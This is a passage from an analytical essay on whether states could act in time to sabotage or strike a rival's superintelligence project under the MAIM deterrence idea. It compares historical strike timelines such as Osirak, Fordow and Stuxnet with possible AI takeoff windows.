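Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. In September 2025, he and his colleague Adam Khoja explained the timing more fully in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that an attacker could be quick because its intelligence agencies and cyber units need little excuse to start work. Spying on rivals and preparing to disrupt their technology are part of their job even when the stakes are low.

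They expect defenders to be slower. The largest data centres give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground, and security at most AI companies is lax. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting itself against all this would take a company a lot of time and effort, and it would fall behind its competitors meanwhile.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose tying the threat of sabotage to an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research and development without people. An intelligence explosion would begin at that point, so a rival that attacked then would be acting before superintelligence existed. They say most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years.

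"Superintelligence Strategy" (2025) recommends an "escalation ladder", on which a state begins with minor sabotage rather than missiles and does more damage if the rival carries on. This makes an accidental war less likely but takes time, because the attacker has to wait after each step to see whether the rival stops. If it took four smaller steps and waited a month after each, it would not launch missiles until the fifth month.

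Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the American use of force against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison supports their argument on speed, since Trump ordered the Fordow raid about eight days after Israel attacked. But the United States had studied Fordow for more than 15 years, Israel had already opened the approach routes, and Iran had no nuclear weapons.

### Hundreds of targets

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed MAIM for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* and found the threat hard to believe. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr later summarised their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. If a state had to hit that many targets, preparation would also take a long time. Israel needed about five months to prepare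 an attack on Iran that hit more than 100 targets on its first night, and Iran's air defences were much weaker than China's or America's.

But an attacker might not need to hit hundreds of targets. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that building the most advanced models takes billions of dollars' worth of hardware in very large data centres. If a few sites hold most of a rival's best chips, striking those sites could be enough to slow it down. The objection would become stronger as companies spread their chips over more sites.

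The RAND researchers also argued that a state close to superintelligence could defeat the threat of attack by reaching superintelligence first, because it could then block the attack. In that case, the time available for a strike would run out at about the time the danger became obvious. They added that the threat gives a rival little reason to stop, because a state loses the same thing whether it halts its own project or another state sabotages it.

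Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if the rival is determined to continue. The rival would have to spend money on protection instead of research, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. This is a more modest claim than that sabotage would deter the rival. The attacker would be delaying the project, and would have to sabotage it again as the rival repaired the damage.

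Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney were also sceptical in an April 2025 post titled "Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work". According to Hendrycks and Khoja, they doubted that states could reliably retaliate or work out who had attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that neither matters, because sabotage stops a project whoever carried it out. That is true of the damage, but small attacks on the escalation ladder are also supposed to serve as warnings, and a company that blames its own engineers for a ruined training run has not been warned.

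Wildeford and Delaney also pointed out that American and Chinese AI were probably only months apart, so perhaps neither country would gain a decisive advantage. But Hendrycks and Khoja think a short lead could grow very quickly once AI does all the research.

### What a rival could see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that states would watch the wrong things. They can count chips and data centres, but progress may depend just as much on new algorithms, model designs or ways of learning from less data. His example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that released a strong model, R1, in January 2025 after spending much less on it than American companies spent on theirs. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

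DeepSeek published its R1 model, so Washington soon learned what the company had achieved. A company that kept a similar advance secret would give no such notice. But R1 did not give China a decisive advantage, and a discovery that did might need so many chips that foreign intelligence agencies would notice them.

Arnold sees three further problems. Many laboratories at many sites are working on advanced AI, which makes them harder for intelligence services to track. A breakthrough could come faster than those services can report it. And spying is provocative, because a state that steals secrets to measure a rival's progress could also use them to catch up. States might also spread false information to make their own projects look less advanced.

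These problems could make a government miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Arnold imagines the United States seeing China stockpile advanced chips and concluding that China was about to pull ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. He fears that each side would then want to strike first, because each would expect the other to strike as soon as it became suspicious.

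Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead states to attack early or by mistake. They say this danger comes from the race to superintelligence rather than from MAIM, and that inspections and monitoring of data centres would reduce it. That may be a fair defence of MAIM as a policy, but it leaves Arnold's point about timing largely unanswered. A government that can't see a rival's project clearly may still act in time if it acts on weak evidence, but this raises the risk of starting a war over a threat that doesn't exist.

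David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that warns about the dangers of superintelligence, thinks the trigger might come too late. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he argues that fully automated research could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that if he is right, states could use the same monitoring to agree on an earlier trigger. With an earlier trigger, a government would have to be willing to attack over something that looked much less dangerous.

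Mazarr, by contrast, thinks superintelligence will come from many small steps, with AI advancing quickly in some fields and slowly in others, and that many discoveries will take years to become usable advantages. A government would then have plenty of time but no particular moment when it had to act. It could keep waiting, as the United States did over China's bomb in 1964, until a strike could no longer achieve much.

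### Noticing the danger without changing policy

Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis all doubted that governments would have the foresight to consider drastic action. Foresight matters because some of the means for such action take years to build. The United States took about seven years to develop the bomb it used against Fordow, and engineers could not have started until the government saw a need for it.

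Hendrycks and Khoja respond that many American national security analysts already understand the stakes, and that people should assume Chinese analysts do too. Their point about existing spies and cyber units also answers part of the objection, because a cyberattack may not need new weapons or doctrine. The point is less convincing for missile strikes on another great power, because political leaders would have to accept an idea that most of them have never seriously considered.

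They expect attitudes to catch up with events, and note that mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which either superpower could destroy the other, would have sounded absurd in 1930. But governments had years after the first atomic bombs to work out that doctrine, and they might have to rethink their AI policy within a single takeoff.

Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, later took a middle position in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which considers an American project that China wants to stop. If the takeoff were very fast, China might not notice until it was too late. If it were very slow, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage, and China would have nothing to prevent. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. But attacking American AI would require a radical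 change in Chinese foreign and military policy, which he thinks might not come in time.

He breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and puts a rough probability on each, assuming that the claims before it are true. Multiplying them gives the last column:

| Claim | Probability | All claims so far |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | about 70% | 70% |
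| China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% | 42% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% | 25% |

Delaney's headline figure is 25 per cent, but 42 per cent is more relevant to whether a state could act in time, because he counts the second claim as true only if the attacks cause a delay of at least six months. His numbers imply a 17 per cent chance that China's attacks cause such a delay but the United States refuses to back down.

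These are one analyst's judgements, and none is about timing alone. The second claim could be false because China reacted too slowly, but also because it feared escalation, hoped to catch up, or never saw the United States cross a clear line. Delaney says the United States might expand its projects gradually so that no single step provoked an attack. He also notes that the claims affect one another, since China would be less likely to attack if it expected the United States to fight.

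He suggests that people who prefer MAIM to an American race should want governments to write contingency war plans, so that leaders have better options if they suddenly decide to stop a rival's project. Standing plans of this kind shortened the American preparations against Fordow. They would save preparation time but would not help leaders recognise the danger. If they raised the second probability from 60 to 80 per cent, the chance that all three claims are true would rise from 25 to about 34 per cent.

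### What leaders would have to believe

Burdette and Demelash treat the problem as political rather than technological. They assume that rapid progress towards AGI continues and ask what would make a government go to war over it. They identify variables that influence preventive war, apply them to AGI, and examine three scenarios that might lead to an attack.

Recognition may partly explain their finding that a state is more likely to fight to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state that already has AGI knows that it is possible and what it can do, while a state that is behind has to judge both from intelligence reports and forecasts. The leading state could therefore decide faster, although it might also feel safer and see less need to attack.

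The RAND paper later appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. In his newsletter Import AI, Jack Clark of Anthropic summed up the paper's answer on whether the AI race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". He warned that advisers who explain to governments how much AI could change the world may help officials prepare but may also make a preventive attack more likely. Briefings that shorten recognition time can therefore also make officials want to strike.

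Many leaders may not believe the warnings. Rendall and colleagues, writing in October 2026, expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction as long as they lack concrete evidence or experience of it. Rendall and colleagues think this complacency makes preventive war less likely, although it also leads states to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI. Delaney writes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, an American breakthrough could surprise China even if its spies had reported everything accurately.

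Mazarr finds that neither the American nor the Chinese government currently expects a sudden reversal of power. American officials think their country is ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which applying AI matters as much as building the best model. He concedes that one dramatic advance could change this.

RAND has tried to learn how officials might respond by running simulated crises. Rich Girven reports that his team ran 52 sessions based on nine scenarios, in which policymakers, researchers and people from industry spent a combined total of more than 1,400 hours. At two hours each, the sessions averaged about 13 people. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on one of these scenarios, Two Moonshots. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, and the participants work out what the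 crisis means and how the United States should respond.

Such exercises can show which options people are willing to consider. They are much less useful for estimating how long a government would take, because participants know from the start that there is a crisis, while real officials might spend most of the available time arguing about whether there is one.

### Protecting AI projects instead of threatening them

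Other RAND proposals would make an attack less useful and less tempting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. A state confident that it could cope with a rival's AGI would have less reason to strike and less need to know exactly how long a takeoff would last.

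Mazarr's plan, Resilient Equilibrium, also relies on protection. Under it, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Mazarr doubts that promises alone would be enough, so the United States would also hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI infrastructure, improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, and invest enough to avoid falling far behind.

Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening AI projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. A rival that saw the United States moving its chips into protected sites might conclude, as Barak did about Iran in 2012, that it had to attack soon or not at all. The danger could be greatest while the work was under way, before the sites were protected well enough to discourage an attack.

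Delaney argues that people who prefer MAIM should want AI companies to build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and to stop short of the strongest cybersecurity. Weaker security would let rivals see more of what a project was doing, and might let them stop it with a cyberattack instead of missiles. But AI companies have strong commercial reasons to refuse, and weak security would also make it easier for a rival or a criminal to steal their models.

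### Whether nuclear retaliation rules out a strike

A government with ample warning and a finished plan might still not attack a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop the other from doing something that looks harmless.

Nuclear weapons discourage such an attack because they allow the victim to retaliate and because they protect the country that has fallen behind. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power. A government can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks, and an attempt to disable every weapon would probably leave some warheads, perhaps dozens, for retaliation. Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues supports this view. A government that trusted its arsenal to survive would have less to fear from a rival's AI and might see no deadline for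 acting against it.

Hendrycks and Khoja think a state that alone possessed superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Leaders who shared that fear would want to strike while their own weapons still worked. But the rival's weapons would also still work, so striking earlier would not by itself make retaliation less likely. Having more time to act would therefore not remove the main danger.

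Suppose leaders think there is a 30 per cent chance that a rival's AI will end their country's independence, and that an attack would cut that to 15 per cent but carry a 10 per cent chance of nuclear war. Attacking is worthwhile only if they think nuclear war would be less than one and a half times as bad as losing their independence. Another six months of deliberation would help only if it changed those estimates.

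Rendall and colleagues point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think a state might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. They think this is especially likely if the rival's AI were plainly going through an intelligence explosion. Kennedy, however, had photographs of Soviet missiles, and he chose a naval blockade over an air strike, announcing it six days after he learned of the missiles. The crisis is better evidence that a government can quickly agree on a risky but limited step than that it would bomb a nuclear power.

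Smaller attacks are less likely to provoke a nuclear response. Delaney lists options ranging from cyberattacks and unattributed sabotage to assassinations, conventional missiles and nuclear weapons, and thinks China is much less likely to choose the more extreme ones. It is unclear whether the milder options would do enough damage, and Rendall and colleagues doubt that anyone knows whether cyberattacks would work. If they would not, a government might have to choose between a quick attack that achieved little and a destructive one it did not dare to order.

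An existing war could make that choice easier. Rendall and colleagues note that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and they expect an AI race to make a war over the island more likely. Delaney thinks that if the United States and China were already fighting over Taiwan, attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish. The two countries' leaders could then probably decide on such an attack much faster, as Trump did in June 2025 when he joined a war that Israel had started.

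## The recorded timelines set against windows of two weeks, three months and a year

Forecasts of an AI takeoff leave open whether a threatened government would have days, months or years, so this section compares the recorded strikes with three windows. Two weeks is about the window Abecassis fears. Three months is roughly the length of the last stretch of the path that Chan and colleagues calculate, when research speeds up from about four to about eleven times today's pace. A year is close to the length of the takeoff in *AI 2027*.

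| Strike | Counted from | Work already done by then | Days to the attack | Shortest window it fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | cabinet vote, October 1980 | about three years of planning | 219 to 235 | a year |
| Israel on al-Kibar, 2007 | Olmert's briefing, 8 March 2007 | identifying the reactor | 182 | a year |
| Israel on Iran, 2025 | Netanyahu's order, November 2024 | target lists, agents in Iran | 195 to 224 | a year |
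| United States on Iran, June 2025 | Israel's attack, 12 June | the bomb, the plan, years of study | 9 | two weeks |
| United States and Israel on Iran, February 2026 | Netanyahu's presentation, 11 February | weeks of moving forces | 17 | three months |

Ranking the governments by speed from this table would be unfair because the counts start at different stages. Begin's starts after his cabinet had voted, while Olmert's starts when he first heard of the reactor. The 17 days in 2026 leave out much of the time spent deciding. The last Situation Room meeting took only about an hour and a half, and The Irish Times reports that by then everyone there knew everyone else's position.

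Some of the results change if the count starts at a different point. Mazzetti, Barnes and colleagues, in *All the President's men*, go back to December 2025, when Netanyahu asked Trump to approve an Israeli attack on Iran's missile sites. The war began 59 to 89 days after that request, which only just fits into three months. Israel's 2025 attack could also fit, at 74 to 104 days, if the count starts in March, because officials told Shih and colleagues that they had decided by then to strike by June. The American raid of June 2025 still fits into two weeks, with about a day to spare, if the count starts at the Camp David briefing, but not if it includes the weeks of planning before that.

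Even without the known waiting time, only one of the three Israeli strikes would probably have met a three-month deadline. Begin's first planned date was at most 46 days after the vote, so he could probably have met it. Olmert would have struck after 96 days without the wait for Washington, about a week too late. Netanyahu's first planned date in 2025 was about 140 to 180 days after his order.

### The timing test, with and without preparation

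These are rough values from the records for the timing test. Trump took about 8 days to give a launch order in June 2025, and Olmert's cabinet took 54 days to give one after Bush refused to strike. For a government with no plan, 140 days is a reasonable estimate of preparation time, since the Joint Chiefs needed about that long to plan an attack on China in 1963 and Israel needed at least that long in 2025. The attack itself takes a day at most.

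The calculation also assumes that the armed forces prepare while the politicians deliberate, as they did in June 2025. A White House official quoted by Al-Monitor (2025) said that Trump was still pursuing diplomacy that week and the Pentagon was "simultaneously preparing the operation".

The last three columns give the longest time a government could spend recognising the danger and still strike before the window closed:

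| Readiness | Decision | Days from acceptance to strike | Two-week window | Three-month window | One-year window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 8 or 54 days | 141 | too late | too late | 224 days |
| Plan ready, forces a month away | 8 days | 31 | too late | 59 days | 334 days |
| Plan and forces ready | 54 days | 55 | too late | 35 days | 310 days |
| Plan and forces ready | 8 days | 9 | 5 days | 81 days | 356 days |

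A government without a plan misses the two-week and three-month windows however fast its leaders decide. If everything is ready, the speed of the leaders' decision matters most. A single leader acting like Trump could meet a two-week deadline, but a divided cabinet could not. A government whose forces are a month away, as most American forces were in January 2026, would also miss the two-week window.

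Most of these margins disappear once recognition time is included. Israel took about eight months (240 days) from noticing the building at al-Kibar to briefing Olmert. With that delay, no government meets the three-month deadline. In the one-year window, governments with a plan still strike in time, but the one without a plan strikes on day 381, 16 days late. If recognition takes 13 months, as long as METR took to publish firm evidence that Anthropic's progress had sped up, every government in the table misses even the one-year window.

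A government can save some of this time by letting its planners start at the first suspicion, before leaders are convinced. The 140 days of planning then fit inside the 240 days of recognition, and even with a 54-day cabinet debate, the strike comes on day 295. The American officers who studied Fordow worked this way, years before any president had to decide whether to strike it.

The 140-day figure understates how long a government starting from nothing would need, because both governments it comes from had already begun preparing. Israel had listed hundreds of targets in Iran by mid-2023. A former intelligence officer quoted in Euronews' *Israel's spy agency used AI and smuggled-in drones to prepare attack* (2025) said that Mossad and the military had worked together for at least three years to lay the groundwork. If a new target needed three years of such groundwork, even a one-year window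 would be far too short.

These comparisons show only whether bombs could land before the deadline, not whether a strike would succeed or be wise. Israel bombed Osirak in time, but The Independent (2021) reported that the raid may have made Saddam want nuclear weapons more. The Americans reached Fordow in nine days but could not say afterwards where Iran's enriched uranium was.

### What carries over to an AI project

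Flight times would be much the same for a data centre as for a reactor. Planners could also do some of the preparation years ahead, as they did for Fordow, because many data centres are large and visible enough to study. A strike on a single undefended site might take less preparation than the strike on Osirak did.

Attacking a project with its computing spread over dozens of sites would be closer to Israel's 2025 campaign than to the raid on Osirak. Planners would have to work out which sites mattered, how to hit them at nearly the same time, and how to get past a great power's air defences. They might also have to plan for repeated attacks as the rival moved its work to surviving chips. All this could easily take longer than the 140 days.

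Execution time hardly mattered in strikes on reactors, because nobody can move a reactor while bombers are on their way. It could matter in a strike on an AI project, because copying a model might take a few hours, and the B-2s took 18 hours to reach Fordow. A rival that noticed the bombers taking off could have copies elsewhere before the bombs fell, though the copies would need chips to run on. An attacker would therefore care more about surprise, or about having forces close by, as the Americans had in February 2026.

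Begin could compare his own timetable with the reactor's estimated start-up date. The biggest difference with an AI project is that a government would have no event comparable to a delivery of fuel or the laying of pipes from which to judge whether it was two weeks or a year from losing its chance to strike.

A government would have to plan for several possible windows at once. Suppose ministers give a 20 per cent chance to a window of two weeks, 30 per cent to three months and 50 per cent to a year. They have a plan and forces ready, but they need 60 days to accept that the danger is real and 54 to decide. They strike on day 115, which is in time only if the window is a year, so their chance of acting in time is 50 per cent. Cutting recognition to 30 days brings the strike forward to day 85 and raises the chance to 80 per cent. Cutting it to zero brings the strike forward to day 55 but doesn't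 raise the chance further, because that is still too late for the two-week window.

Trump's quick decisions may not be a good guide either. By February 2026 he seemed to expect a very short war, and The Irish Times reports that Iran's tepid response to the June 2025 raid had reinforced this impression. Leaders considering an attack on a nuclear power's AI project would have no such experience to reassure them, and the possibility of nuclear retaliation would give them much more to argue about. The 54 days that Olmert's cabinet took seem a better estimate for their debate than Trump's 8, though it may take longer.

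### Whether covert sabotage would be faster

A cyberattack takes effect almost as soon as somebody triggers it and needs no tankers or carriers, but getting into a position to trigger it is harder. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, a computer virus believed to have been made by the United States and Israel, which destroyed centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant.

*Revealed* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019) reports that the CIA and Mossad asked the Dutch intelligence service for help in 2004. The Dutch had already recruited an Iranian engineer, who posed as a mechanic from a front company, got into Natanz and supplied information that Stuxnet's developers needed. The attack began to set back Iran's programme in 2007, about three years after the request, even though the Dutch had already recruited their agent when the request came. According to the Jerusalem Post's *Secret Dutch mole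 aided Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuke program*, the Dutch were useful because Iran's centrifuges descended from designs that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had stolen from a company in the Netherlands. The article adds that it took years of negotiation to persuade the Dutch and their agent to cooperate.

Three years is about three times the longest window considered here. A government that started from nothing and worked at Stuxnet's pace would take far longer than one that started planning an air raid.

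Sabotage of this kind works through the victim's own machines, so the attacker needs access beforehand. Bombing a building doesn't require knowing what software runs inside it, but a saboteur has to learn how the system works, find a weakness, get in, and stay unnoticed until the attack. Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* that this secrecy and dependence on someone else's systems force a trade-off between speed, control and the intensity of the damage, in which more of one usually means less of the others. He tests the idea on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, which included five major disruptive cyber operations, and finds that the limits held even for a leading cyber power attacking a much weaker country.

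If he is right, sabotage is poorly suited to a short window. The attacker would need to act fast enough to meet the deadline and do enough damage to delay the rival by months. It would also want tight control, since an attack that spread to hospitals or power grids could start the war it was meant to avoid.

Healey (2022) thinks the claim that such operations have limited use ignores several key factors. Neslony (2026), who spent more than 20 years in American cyber operations, accepts in *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow* that the trade-off describes how U.S. Cyber Command has worked, but he blames its organisation and denies that it has to work that way. Its operational force has roughly 6,200 people in 135 teams, but he says only dozens of those people can build and adapt tools during an operation, so work that could take hours takes weeks or months. During the campaign against the Islamic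 State, this work took so long that commanders began planning without it.

Neslony wants a force that can deliver within 30 minutes, but most of his examples are tasks like finding a hostage before her captors move her, where a little information is enough. He still expects high-end damage to hardened targets, such as the attack on Iran's centrifuges, to require months or years of development. So the disagreement matters less here than it first appears, unless an AI company is an easy target. It might be, since Hendrycks and Khoja call security at most such companies lax, while Iran's centrifuges were in a guarded enrichment plant at Natanz.

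A government that already had access would be in about the same position as one with bombers on the runway, or perhaps a better one. It could start working to gain that access as ordinary espionage, long before any minister accepted that the rival's AI was dangerous. If it then decided in 8 days, it could meet the two-week deadline.

But Neslony describes footholds in an adversary's network as fragile, slow to turn into weapons and often unusable when needed. A general can tell ministers roughly how late they can decide on an air strike, but a cyber option could disappear overnight, which may push leaders to act early. The Jerusalem Post suggests that losing the Dutch agent's access to Natanz may have been one reason Mossad reportedly used later versions of the virus more aggressively, against American advice.

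Neslony also wants to save decision time by approving certain cyber operations in advance, much as a specialist on the ground is allowed to call in air strikes within agreed rules. This makes sense for a hostage rescue, but a president seems very unlikely to let a junior officer decide to sabotage Chinese AI. A cabinet that approved such sabotage in advance would be deciding before it had seen the evidence.

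### How much AI could speed up the attacker

Governments could use AI to speed up their own work, and Israel has already begun to do so. An officer who helped select targets for the June 2025 attack told the Associated Press, in a report carried by Euronews, that AI helped his colleagues sift quickly through large amounts of data they had obtained. The effort started in October 2024, a month before Netanyahu's order. They sorted possible targets into categories such as leadership, military and infrastructure, and the officer compiled a list of generals with details of where they worked and spent their free time. An earlier AP investigation found that the Israeli military also used American-made AI models in Gaza and Lebanon to search intelligence and intercepted communications for its enemies' movements.

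The officer spoke anonymously, and nobody has published an estimate of how long the same work would have taken without AI. But after three months of AI-assisted sifting, Israel's intelligence teams still had no workable approach. Better software might have led them to one sooner, or they may have needed time to drop a bad idea.

Neslony expects more from AI agents in cyber operations. He thinks the best operators could teach their methods to agents, which would then handle time-consuming steps such as reconnaissance, checking access and choosing tools. He is making a proposal because he wants the force reformed, and he doesn't report results.

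Even a large speedup from AI would apply only to part of the preparation. Suppose 100 of the 140 days go to analysis and planning, and 40 to moving forces and training crews. If AI makes the analysis and planning five times as fast, preparation takes 20 + 40 = 60 days and the strike comes on day 61. That would be enough for a government with no plan to fit into the three-month window, with 29 days left for recognition. If AI did the analysis and planning instantly, the strike would still come on day 41, or on day 55 if the cabinet took 54 days to decide, and both are far longer than two weeks.

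Ships and aircraft would take as long to arrive as they do now. Days after the February 2026 war began, Caine said that more aircraft were still on their way "just based on the time it took to get it out there", according to the Washington Examiner. Agents, too, have to move at human speed, as Mossad's did when they smuggled drones into Iran.

AI might save the most time in recognition. American analysts knew of the building at al-Kibar for three years without realising that it was a reactor. A system that could compare every unexplained building with scattered reports of North Korean visitors might have linked the two much earlier. A similar system could look for an AI project by combining data on power use, chip purchases and recruitment with stolen test results. But recognition ends only when leaders accept the finding, and a president who remembers the faulty intelligence on Iraq may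 want to know how the system reached it. Checking the finding could use up some of the time saved.

AI would save less time in the decision itself. In February 2026 American analysts tested Netanyahu's claims overnight, so AI could have saved at most a day. The rest of the time went on persuading people, consulting allies and negotiating with Iran. When Witkoff and Kushner offered Iran free nuclear fuel for the life of its programme, the Iranians needed time to consider the offer and reject it, and AI in Washington could not have made them answer sooner.

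The state most likely to want a strike may be the one with the weaker AI. If it fears a rival because the rival's systems have pulled ahead, it has to monitor the rival and plan the strike with its own weaker systems, while the rival can use better ones to hide its progress, detect preparations for a strike and spread its computing over more sites. A state that was ahead and wanted to keep its monopoly would have the advantage instead, and the hours or days that AI saves would help it more.
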